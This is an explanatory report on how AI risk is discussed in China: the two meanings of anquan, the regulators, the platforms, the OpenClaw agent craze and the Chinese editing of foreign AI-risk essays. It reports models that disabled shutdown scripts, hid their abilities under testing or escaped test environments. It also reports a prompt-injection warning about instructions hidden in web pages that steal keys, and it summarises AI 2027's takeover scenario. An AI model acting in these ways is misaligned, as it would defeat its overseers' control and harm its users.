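# Where AI Risk Is Debated in China, and How the Venue Shapes the Debate

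## What do people in China mean by AI risk, and where do they discuss it?

People in China discuss AI risk on WeChat and other social platforms, in the technology press, in journals and at conferences, in think tank reports, on technical standards committees, and in memos that only officials read. They do not all have the same risks in mind. A censor who wants chatbots to avoid the subject of Taiwan and a computer scientist who wants machines that people can always switch off may both say that they work on AI *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security".

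The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, regulates most of these places and reads or writes in many of them. It does not act as one body. The *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) advises caution about any claim that "China does X", because even the party-state consists of offices and people with their own plans.

### Safety, security and political content

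*Anquan* means both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protecting against attack or political threat). *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" in March 2026. The manual gives advice on OpenClaw, an AI agent that Chinese users nickname the lobster. *Anquan* is translated as "security" in the ministry's name and as "safe" in the manual's title.

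An official Chinese slogan about AI is ambiguous because *anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure". In September 2026 TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published a new framework on AI risks. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, paraphrased experts as saying that China wants to steer AI in an "*anquan*, reliable and controllable" direction. If *anquan* means "safe", the slogan means that AI should not malfunction and that people should be able to stop it. If it means "secure", the slogan means that the Chinese state should have a hold over China's AI, and that no attacker or foreign supplier should.

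Specialists have interpreted the slogan both ways. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he judged that senior leaders had for years used the slogan with national security and sovereign control in mind. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* noted the same words in an essay on how AI could reshape civilisation and global power, and took them as a hint of concern about loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

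Official English texts translate *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". On the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it is "Safety" in the document's name and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's. The English text of version 1.0, which the European standards project SESEC reproduced as *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), has a heading about "AI safety governance" directly above a commitment to "sustainable security". The risks listed in version 3.0 include foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software, which few English speakers would consider a matter of AI safety. The translator Jeffrey Ding writes "safety/security", as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

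In official usage, AI risk also includes political speech. Georgetown University's CSET notes in its translation of a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, that the draft deals mainly with content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, examined the finished standard in 2025. It requires developers to guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body involved in the drafting helped write one set of sample questions, which checks whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to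 state power.

Colville argues from this that Western researchers who see Chinese and foreign views converging are partly reading their own meaning into a Chinese word. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, took it as a sign of surprising consensus between American and Chinese developers. Colville points out that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standard, and infers that they probably understood the pledge in the standard's terms, with political security first. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programmes and praised the government's work instead. The third recommended some, along with state-sponsored ones.

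The chatbot test is small, and it shows that content controls reach the models, which Sheehan and Singer accept. It cannot show whether the same companies and officials also worry about weapons or runaway systems. The standards cover a mix of risks. CSET notes that an earlier version included algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, all of which regulators elsewhere recognise.

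A July 2024 document from the Party's leaders also provides direct evidence that *anquan* sometimes has nothing to do with speech. In it, they called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the clause came in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a different section dealt with AI-generated content. The follow-up was less clear. An official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international norms, and only a later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

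The 2026 framework is more explicit. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems. This passage is not about censorship, however *anquan* is translated.

Colville's argument is stronger on what companies have to do. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the first national standards on AI security covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks. Sheehan said in a 2026 interview, AI Proem's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, that China had no concrete binding rules requiring safeguards against catastrophic risks.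 A foreign reader could therefore predict very little about what a joint statement in favour of "AI safety" commits a Chinese signatory to do. A joint statement about models that resist shutdown would be harder to misunderstand.

### Four kinds of risk

TC260 sorts risks by whether they arise inside the technology, in its use, or in its wider effects on society. This suits engineers but splits related harms across categories. Illegal output appears under both models and training data, and escape from human control appears partly under models and partly under social effects. Sorting risks by the harm people fear gives four groups.

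**Content and political risk** has the longest regulatory history. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces that history to a 2017 backlash against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms choose what users read. The Party saw this as a threat to its power to set the public agenda. Information control became a central goal of the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots issued between 2021 and 2023.

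**Social harm** covers job loss, fraud and impersonation, emotional dependence on chatbots, and harm to children. Concern about job loss has risen fastest. In early 2024 Sheehan asked a group of American and Chinese policy specialists to rank seven AI risks, and the Chinese specialists put labour effects sixth. A year later some of them had changed their minds. In the AI Proem interview he called the growing concern about jobs perhaps the biggest change in how China sees AI risk. The ranking was informal, but he has since followed the same shift through state media, online discussion and policy documents.

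**Misuse** means that people use AI to do serious damage, for example to build weapons or attack computer networks. The vocabulary can mislead here too. The 2025 framework warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer explain that the worry was that terrorists might get such knowledge from an AI system, not that a system might escape its operators.

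**Loss of control** in that second sense has moved from scientific papers into official texts. In the preface to the 2026 framework, TC260 says that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance over whether its development could outrun human control. The same month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. But a major state-affiliated think tank ranked the risk medium to low because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Specialists group loss of control with severe misuse under the term frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable systems.

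All four compete with a fear of falling behind the United States. Chinese policy advisers like to quote a Party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". On that view, slow progress is an *anquan* problem. TC260 lists promoting AI innovation as the first priority in a document about risk.

### The main government bodies

Three bodies matter most, and the AI Proem interview gives a short history of each. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), founded in 2014 to bring the internet under political control, has close ties to the Party's propaganda department. It wrote the binding AI rules, which require companies to register their models, test them before release and label some AI-generated images. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industrial use of AI and oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications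 Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body. The ministry also set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, according to the *China x AI Reference list*.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) grew out of the old state planning apparatus and can fund projects such as computing centres. Sheehan believes, based partly on what people told him, that the top leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy around 2023 because the CAC's focus on control had gone too far for a weak economy. In support of this, the NDRC signed none of the earlier AI regulations but has been listed second among the issuing bodies since 2023. He has also heard that the NDRC is among the bodies most worried about jobs.

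### Where the discussion takes place

The same warning can reach millions of people or a single vice minister, depending on the venue. Venues differ in who may speak, who reads the statements, who can remove them, and whether any official must respond.

| Venue | Who may speak | Who reads | Who can remove a statement | Must an official respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social platforms | Anyone with a registered account | The public, and officials who watch public opinion | The platform, by its own choice or on a regulator's order | No |
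| Technology media | Journalists, editors, invited contributors | Engineers, company staff, investors, some officials | The outlet, the platform that hosts it, or a regulator | No |
| Academic journals and conferences | Researchers whom editors or organisers accept, and invited guests | Specialists in China and abroad | Editors, organisers or the author's institution | No, though officials attend large conferences |
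| Think tanks | Staff and invited co-authors | Ministries, companies, foreign analysts | The think tank or the body above it | No, though the body above it is a likely reader |
| Standards bodies | Experts from companies, universities and state institutes; outsiders may comment on drafts | Regulators and the companies they supervise | The committee or the regulator that guides it | Only within the drafting process |
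| Closed advice to officials | Scholars, state journalists and think tank staff with access | The officials who receive it | Recipients control who else sees it | No, though a senior reader can order action |

No entry in the last column is a plain yes. Officials respond to public anger, but at their own discretion. Two Chinese policy specialists told Sheehan that an online outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan had pushed the government to think harder about jobs. Sheehan said in the AI Proem interview that the authorities have also told platforms to tone down posts warning people they will fall behind unless they adopt AI agents.

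Fewer people can take part in the venues towards the bottom of the table. TC260 worked on the 2026 framework under CAC guidance, with two specialised institutes (one of them the CAC's own technical centre) and other research bodies and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. Scientists do well under this arrangement. Sheehan argues that Chinese academics often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts because they fill the government's advisory bodies while business leaders keep a lower profile. Gao Wen, who runs a major AI laboratory, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group.

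It is harder to establish who reads this material. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* argues that contributors to technology outlets such as AI Era and Synced may sway policymakers and key staff at AI companies. That claim is inferred from how earlier rules came about, and nobody has measured the influence. It is easier to see what reaches the public. The lobster manual, for example, passed a million views on the social platform Xiaohongshu. These groups also meet at large conferences. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where scientists and think tank heads also spoke and experts held policy workshops on the side.

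Of the venues where AI risk is discussed, standards bodies come closest to obliging anyone to act. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the 2026 framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after the 2025 version appeared, TC260 was inviting organisations to help turn its system of risk grades into a formal standard. CSET (2025) found that the standards-setting body had become less transparent, so outsiders may find this work harder to follow.

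### Talks with other countries

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and officials can make commitments on their government's behalf. China and the United Kingdom held their first Track 1 talks on AI in 2025, and China and the United States launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, around the time of President Trump's state visit. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, so officials can hear and test ideas without committing anyone to them. Track 2 talks include only private experts, who can speak more freely, and no government has to adopt what they agree.

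Private talks let participants ask what the other side means by *anquan*. Sheehan, who runs risk-ranking exercises with specialists from both countries, listens for whether people can explain how a particular rule is meant to work. Those who can have probably thought about the problem, he told AI Proem, while those who can only repeat that humans must control the machines probably haven't thought about it much.

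## Who discusses AI on WeChat, Zhihu and other platforms?

Anyone in China with a registered account can write about AI on social media, but the main writers differ by platform. Academics, journalists and companies wrote most of the WeChat articles on AI ethics that researchers found up to 2020. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, most writers were individuals who stated no relevant expertise. In 2026, users of Weibo and Xiaohongshu argued about products they already used: an AI agent that was expensive to run and easy to attack, and AI companions that companies had switched off.

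### How the platforms work

WeChat is a messaging app with more than a billion users. Its public accounts publish articles to subscribers, some as long as an academic paper. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, put the number of public accounts at about 8.5 million, many with several million subscribers. Readers mostly see articles that friends forward or that come from accounts they subscribe to, so organisations with staff and a known name have an advantage. Government bodies also publish on WeChat. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, describes posts in which the Ministry of State Security explains how foreign spies work and how citizens can report them.

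Zhihu resembles the American site Quora. One user asks a question, others answer it, and the site puts the answer with the most likes or replies at the top. An unknown programmer can therefore reach more readers than a professor if other users like the answer. Most users work in the technology industry, study computer science or belong to other highly educated groups. Few share details of who they are, though many state their profession.

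Weibo carries short public posts, and its trending list shows which topics are drawing attention. Humorous and angry posts both spread well there. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence [人工智障]* translated an article about AI failures by a comedy blogger with more than 30 million Weibo followers, who asked whether one character in the Chinese word for AI stood for "intellectual disability". In 2018 Weibo users attacked the AI start-up Megvii over a demonstration video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions in schools. The Ministry of Education later issued guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in education. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite this as a case of online criticism putting pressure on government. The order of events fits that reading but does not prove it.

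In 2020 a popular video on the video site Bilibili showed a journalism student from Tsinghua University interviewing two young Megvii researchers about AI ethics, and an article about the video then circulated widely on WeChat. Researchers know less about Bilibili than about the text platforms because video is harder to analyse. *Intelligent education*, a study of reactions to generative AI in schools and universities, analysed the text of more than 40,000 comments from Bilibili, Weibo and the short-video app Douyin.

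Posts on Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, combine pictures with short accounts of personal experience. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform has around 400 million monthly users, concentrated among people born after 1995. Users find posts through recommendations and search, so a post with practical advice can keep attracting readers who need it. Someone deciding whether to install an AI agent might look there for posts by people who have already tried one.

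### AI ethics on WeChat and Zhihu up to 2020

Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied who was shaping the discussion of AI ethics and what worried those people. They searched WeChat and Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" in posts up to 31 December 2020. They used the search engine Sogou for WeChat, and Baidu for Zhihu, later adding Sogou for Zhihu too. The earliest results dated from November 2014.

The WeChat search returned 1,173 posts. The two researchers removed duplicates, advertisements for events and books, purely factual news reports and articles without text, which left 395. From 1,123 Zhihu threads, they kept 124 questions with three answers each, or 372 posts. They then coded the posts by hand for the type of author, any foreign sources, the field under discussion, whether the author saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, and up to three reasons and three recommendations. To check that they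 applied the categories consistently, both researchers first coded 20 items from each platform and compared the results.

| | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote the posts** | | |
| Academics | 47.1% | 14% |
| Media | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| Technology industry | 18% | 16.1% |
| General public | 6.3% | 65.3% |
| Government-affiliated bodies (on WeChat, also party-state media) | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| **What they wrote** | | |
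| Saw AI mainly as a risk | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Saw AI mainly as beneficial | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| Discussed AI and labour | 4% | 16.4% |
| Made a recommendation | 63.5% | 14.2% |

Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted Zhihu users as general public if they were anonymous or unverified, or had an uninformative profile, so this group probably includes some engineers and academics who preferred not to identify themselves. The government share on WeChat understates the state's presence because the researchers classified scholars by profession, even if they worked for the state. For example, Duan Weiwen, one of the most prolific authors, worked at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The most prolific account of any kind belonged to Tencent Research Institute, whose parent company owns WeChat.

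Non-governmental organisations were almost absent. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found one Chinese environmental group on WeChat and no group that specialised in AI governance. Nearly all the institutional participants came from universities, companies or the media, and each had an employer or a regulator to consider.

Health care was the most common specific field on WeChat, at 11.6% of articles, and labour the least common, while on Zhihu the most common was labour and the least common was health care. The platforms differed partly because different people wrote on them. In 2020 academics posted several papers on WeChat about AI in diagnosis, prescription and medical monitoring. Zhihu users asked whether AI would put people out of work, and some answered with Marxist theory. One argued that capitalists would hold AI back because workers without wages could not buy what the machines produced, and that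 common ownership would remove the problem.

WeChat authors worried most about who is responsible when an AI system fails (18.1% of concerns), then privacy (16.5%) and bias (16.1%). On Zhihu, jobs accounted for 11.7% of concerns and privacy for only 2.9%. Concerns about the future of humanity made up 9.1% of the total on Zhihu and 10.3% on WeChat, so the figures do not clearly support Mao and Shi-Kupfer's conclusion that Zhihu users emphasized this topic more. They did find that Zhihu users, especially before 2018, often imagined machines overtaking people. Zhihu users were therefore discussing loss of control years before TC260 published the first version of its framework in 2024, though they usually took the idea from science fiction.

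About two thirds of the WeChat articles cited a source from the United States or Europe. The principles cited most often were the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but the European Commission's ethics guidelines and Microsoft's AI principles also appeared frequently. Some academics discussed how Chinese schools and hospitals might apply the European guidelines. This interest in foreign work has continued in the technology press, which publishes translations of essays on AI risk. Zhihu users seldom cited foreign research and more often mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*.

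WeChat authors most often recommended laws, regulations and standards, which made up 31.2% of their proposals. On Zhihu the most common advice, at 28.3%, was that people should adapt, for example by learning to program. The Zhihu figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Only about 53 Zhihu posts recommended anything, so 28.3% probably represents around 15 pieces of advice.

### What the samples miss

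A search in 2020 would miss any article that a censor, a platform or its author removed in 2018, and the surviving articles don't show how many are missing. Mao and Shi-Kupfer do not list deletion among their study's limitations, although they describe censorship and official efforts to guide opinion. Deletion probably makes the sample milder than the original discussion, since censors have more reason to remove an attack on government surveillance than an essay on medical ethics.

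Yuan and colleagues give a rare indication of how quickly posts can disappear. They randomly selected 120 Xiaohongshu posts about the withdrawal of AI companions, dated April to August 2026. When they returned to collect the comments, 31 of the posts were no longer public. Of the posts from before the main shutdown in mid-July, 18% were gone, compared with 41% of those from after it. The researchers do not say who removed them. Users may have deleted or hidden some, and the platform may have taken down others. The rate may not apply to WeChat articles on ethics, but in a sample that goes back six years, articles have had much longer to disappear.

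Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledge that searching for "AI" also missed posts that mentioned only a specific technology, such as facial recognition. This could help explain why WeChat authors took most of their examples of bias from abroad, such as an Amazon recruiting system that favoured men. The only Chinese examples of discrimination concerned companies that used algorithms to charge customers different prices. The WeChat authors may also have thought it safer to criticise Amazon than a Chinese police force, or may have been summarising American research.

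Users sometimes avoid obvious keywords. To find posts about using chatbots to tell fortunes, *Divination by Prompt* (2026) searched Xiaohongshu for *xuanxue*. Users write this as a coded term for divination because platforms often flag "fortune telling" as superstition, so a search for only the plain term would have missed those posts.

Some of the posts that remain are also insincere. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a large for-profit industry in China that monitors and manages public opinion, partly through inauthentic activity on social media. The share of posts taking a given view is therefore a poor substitute for an opinion poll, but it is better evidence of which arguments people have been able to make in public.

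### Does WeChat follow state media?

An earlier study found far less debate. *Contested Chinese dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2022; first published online in 2020) compared WeChat articles about AI with those on the *People's Daily* website, using 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018. The two were similar and contained little critical debate, although the researchers had expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view. Companies and government agencies dominated both, and most articles were about AI's economic potential and were strongly positive.

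This is compatible with Mao and Shi-Kupfer's findings, because the two teams selected articles differently. Zeng and colleagues collected articles about AI in general and used software to sort them by topic and compare positive with negative words. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for ethics and then discarded articles that expressed no opinion. Even if all 395 of their WeChat articles were among the 140,000, they would make up less than 0.3% of them. Readers could find plenty of criticism of AI on WeChat if they looked for it, but would otherwise mostly see good news about industry.

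Criticism of AI can also agree with official policy. The government's 2017 AI plan promised ethical norms and a system of laws by 2030, so a professor who called for regulation was supporting a stated government goal. Many of the WeChat articles on ethics were cautious. The largest group, 37.7%, described both benefits and risks, often with the remark that AI is a double-edged sword.

Measuring tone can also hide differences in content. In *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) compared what Zhihu users and the *People's Daily* wrote about the United States between 2011 and 2022. Both became more negative, but the opinions they expressed differed considerably. Something similar may be true of AI, since a ministry and an engineer can both be enthusiastic about it for different reasons.

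Both AI studies are now dated because their data end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Most people at that time had never used a chatbot for work or companionship.

### Jobs and companions

Zhihu users still discuss AI's effect on jobs. In December 2025 the Beijing labour authorities publicised a case in which an arbitrator ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan, about $114,000. State media said the ruling would reassure workers, but many Zhihu users were unconvinced, according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*. They argued that most employees would never go to arbitration, partly because a record of it might put off future employers, and that a company that lost would only pay the severance it had owed from the start. Stephen G. chose these comments to illustrate an article,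 so they don't show how common the complaint is.

The study by Yuan and colleagues is more systematic. It concerns new measures that five government agencies issued in April 2026 on AI services that imitate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors and forbid companies to induce emotional dependence. Before they took effect on 15 July, several large companies restricted or shut down user-created characters. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to pick out relevant Xiaohongshu posts, then read 89 of them along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

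Regulators were worried about emotional dependence, but many of these users saw the harm as losing a companion they had talked to for years. They shared tools for saving conversations and advice on rebuilding a character elsewhere, though some found that the copy did not seem like the same companion. Some blamed the new rules, while others pointed out that rival services were still running and suspected companies of using the rules as an excuse.

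One user accused ByteDance of closing characters on its chatbot Doubao to push people towards Maoxiang, its companion app, and called for a boycott. Another replied that Maoxiang had its own safeguards and served a different purpose. Maoxiang users objected to a campaign of bad reviews that could harm their own companions. Many people accepted some regulation and suggested stronger protection for children, more choice for adults, longer notice and a right to export their data.

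These discussions contain more direct criticism of a government measure than the older WeChat articles do, and at least some of it stayed online long enough for researchers to collect it. The study does not show that regulators or companies changed anything in response. *How public discourse on medical AI shapes governance expectations* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents public discussion of medical AI on Weibo more optimistically, as an emerging form of accountability from below. Officials can use online discussion to learn what people expect, but showing that it changed a rule requires evidence from the officials' side.

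### The OpenClaw craze

In spring 2026 the government became a prominent voice about AI risk on social media, prompted by OpenClaw, an AI agent nicknamed the "lobster". The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released it in November 2025. OpenClaw can work through a user's files, send emails and install software, so an attacker who gains control of it may gain control of the whole computer.

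On 6 March nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters for help installing OpenClaw. Two days later "raising lobsters", slang for using OpenClaw, was among the most discussed topics on Weibo, according to the Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). But on 11 March a local newspaper reported that someone had already paid 199 yuan to remove a lobster that cost 500 yuan to install (*花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了*, 2026).

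Ordinary users complained mainly about money and time. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) translated a Weibo post by the technology blogger Yuan Guoxing, who calculated that serious work with OpenClaw could cost from tens to several hundred yuan a day. Yuan wrote that people worried about being unable to afford it if they installed it and about being left behind if they didn't.

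Security warnings came mostly from the state. The industry ministry issued an alert on 5 February, and in early March an account linked to the state secrets administration urged government agencies to be extremely cautious. On 10 March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile". It warned, for example, that an attacker could hide instructions in a web page and trick the agent into revealing the keys to a user's system, according to Jiang's *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). A week later, the Ministry of State Security published its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (MLex, 2026) reports that the manual covered hijacked devices, stolen data and malicious plugins.

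These warnings reached far beyond security specialists. The manual had a million views on Xiaohongshu, and Concordia AI reports that WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* article about the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times. The ministry had borrowed the users' joke for the manual's title and offered advice people could follow at home. State media and platforms work on this style deliberately. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* describes a session at a 2026 media forum on how a more human touch can help official messages go viral. Weibo's executive editor-in-chief and staff from the *People's Daily* attended the session.

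It is less clear how much users influenced the government. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* attributes the regulators' action to a backlash from "lobster victims". The backlash cannot explain the February alert, which came before the craze and followed the ministry's own monitoring of insecure installations. Complaints may have encouraged the more detailed advice that came later. Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that on 22 March the emergency team and an industry association issued separate recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 also drafted a guide that covered the agent from installation to removal.

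While national agencies were issuing warnings, the Longgang district of Shenzhen was encouraging the development of AI agents. It proposed awards of up to 2 million yuan for developers who contributed important code. According to Global Voices, the official warnings led many users to switch to Chinese versions of the agent, which they considered safer.

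## What happens to foreign warnings about AI in Chinese media?

Chinese technology media often summarise foreign warnings about AI within a day of publication. They usually keep the prediction that AI could escape human control and cut the passages that present China or the Communist Party as a threat. Forums and small blogs keep more of those passages, but the blogs have very few readers.

### Nine versions of "AI 2027"

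In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and the Chinese government gathers the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent. In one ending the race continues and AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee brings AI under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. The scenario also includes a coup against the Chinese Communist Party and Chinese AI systems that betray the Party.

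*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) compares nine Chinese versions from the first few days.

| Venue | What it kept | What it cut or changed | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Era on WeChat, then Sina Finance and The Paper | AI that improves itself and takes power by December 2027 | Everything about China in the timeline | Not known |
| Zhihu discussion | The race, chip controls, the difficulty of controlling AI | Users debated the English original | 155,480 |
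| Bilibili walkthrough | Most early scenes involving China | Protests against the Chinese government; the extinction ending | 105 |
| Bilibili podcast excerpt | Forecasts for 2025 and 2026; AI speeding up its own development | Later parts on the race with China and on AI with the wrong goals | 844 |
| Weibo post | A serious tone and a brief mention of the race | Details of the race | Not given |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | Stolen weights; Chinese AI betraying its makers | The ending in which people keep some control | Not given |
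| Juejin, a site for programmers | The race, the theft, Taiwan and both endings | Little, though the post was brief | 24 |
| Tencent News | A short timeline, including China's "awakening" to advanced AI | The rivalry between the two countries | Not given |
| Yumiok, a small website | The main timeline | Everything about China | Not given |

AI Era's article had the widest distribution. In its headline, AI Era announced that AI would take over the world in 2027 and turn people into NPCs, the background characters in a video game. The article's timeline ended with humans a few months from losing control. The editors were evidently willing to alarm readers, but they left China out of the timeline. The article closed with foreign critics who considered the scenario unscientific.

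Sina Finance and The Paper, a state media outlet, republished AI Era's article, so readers of all three outlets saw the same edited version. Other writers probably copied from it too, since several repeated AI Era's mistake of calling the 71-page scenario a 76-page document.

Zhihu users seem to have read the scenario in English. Some dismissed it as "semi-science fiction" meant to influence American policy, while one took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had done well. Many objected to the portrayal of China as the villain, and a few wanted Beijing to be tougher on the United States. People could therefore discuss China's role before a large audience, but most who did were rejecting the portrayal, which is safer than repeating it. AI Era, by contrast, would have had to describe Chinese theft and a disloyal Chinese AI in its own voice.

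Liu Wei's blog did describe them, though it thinly disguised China as "East Big" (东大). The blog ran on WordPress, which is difficult to use from inside China, so Liu may live elsewhere. The Juejin post, titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", was the most faithful of the nine. The early study suggests that the science fiction label let the writer publish sensitive material without being censored. It may have, but censors had little reason to look at a post with 24 views after two weeks.

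The podcast excerpt is weak evidence of censorship. The uploader posted the first four parts, 46 minutes in all, of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. The early study treats the cut as an editorial choice to avoid questions of control and power. But the uploader may simply have stopped after the fourth part, since the cut also removed a harmless discussion of whether AI can transform science.

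Tencent's writer called the scenario scare-mongering but worth reading. The timeline kept only one mention of China, a flattering line in which the country "fully awakens" in mid-2026. The writer joked that China had already woken up ahead of schedule.

### Four essays and 61 sources

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, looked for the same pattern in coverage of four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. His study, which AI Frontiers published in May 2026, covers 61 mainland Chinese sources.

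| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The United States should keep its lead through a huge government AI project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
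| "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A race between the United States and China could end in disaster | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic) | Powerful AI brings several severe risks that people can still manage | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Duff found that 85% of the sources, or about 52, took no position on the essay they covered. He describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. The figure is better evidence of seriousness than of sympathy, because a neutral article may only summarize the essay. AI Era's article on Amodei is clearer evidence of sympathy, because it called him "gentle and elegant" even though he campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

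Competition between the United States and China came up in 43% of the sources, usually in passing. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" (roughly a dozen articles) and 18% for Amodei's essay (roughly four). The essays themselves must explain some of this gap, since "AI 2027" is a story about that race, whereas Amodei discusses five kinds of risk and China matters mainly to one of them. A writer short of space could leave the rivalry out of an article on Amodei's essay for innocent reasons. Duff also gives no figure for American or European coverage of the same essays, so it is hard to tell whether 43% is unusually low.

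Individual edits reveal more than the percentages. One headhunting firm published a translation of Amodei's essay that replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". Another outlet wrote about the misuse of AI to seize power without connecting it to the Chinese government.

### A "full translation" of Amodei

The financial news provider Wallstreetcn published what it called a full translation of Amodei's essay. Duff reports that the translation left out only the paragraph singling out the Party as a threat. An English version on a brokerage app, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test! Anthropic CEO warns* (2026), leaves out more, though it may differ from the Chinese text that Duff read.

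In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei lists four ways a government could use AI to gain or keep power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Wallstreetcn's version omits surveillance, though a later passage still refers to it as an item on the list. The version also cuts the lines about TikTok and the Party from the propaganda entry, and replaces a demand that nobody sell chips to the Party with a general remark that chips are a bottleneck.

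Amodei ranks the actors he worries about "in order of severity", with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Wallstreetcn removed the Party from the list but kept the phrase about severity, so its readers could reasonably conclude that Amodei considers democracies the greatest danger.

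The translation keeps other politically sensitive passages. It still names Taiwan as a democracy under attack, proposes helping democracies weaken authoritarian governments from within, and even suggests that people may no longer be able to accept dictatorship once AI is powerful. It also says that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips and that there is no reason to help it catch up.

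Most of the missing passages mention the Party by name, so an editor or a piece of software may have searched for the name and removed the text around it. A censor who read the whole essay for political danger would probably have cut more. Some omissions may be accidental, such as that of a clause about the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which is not obviously sensitive in China.

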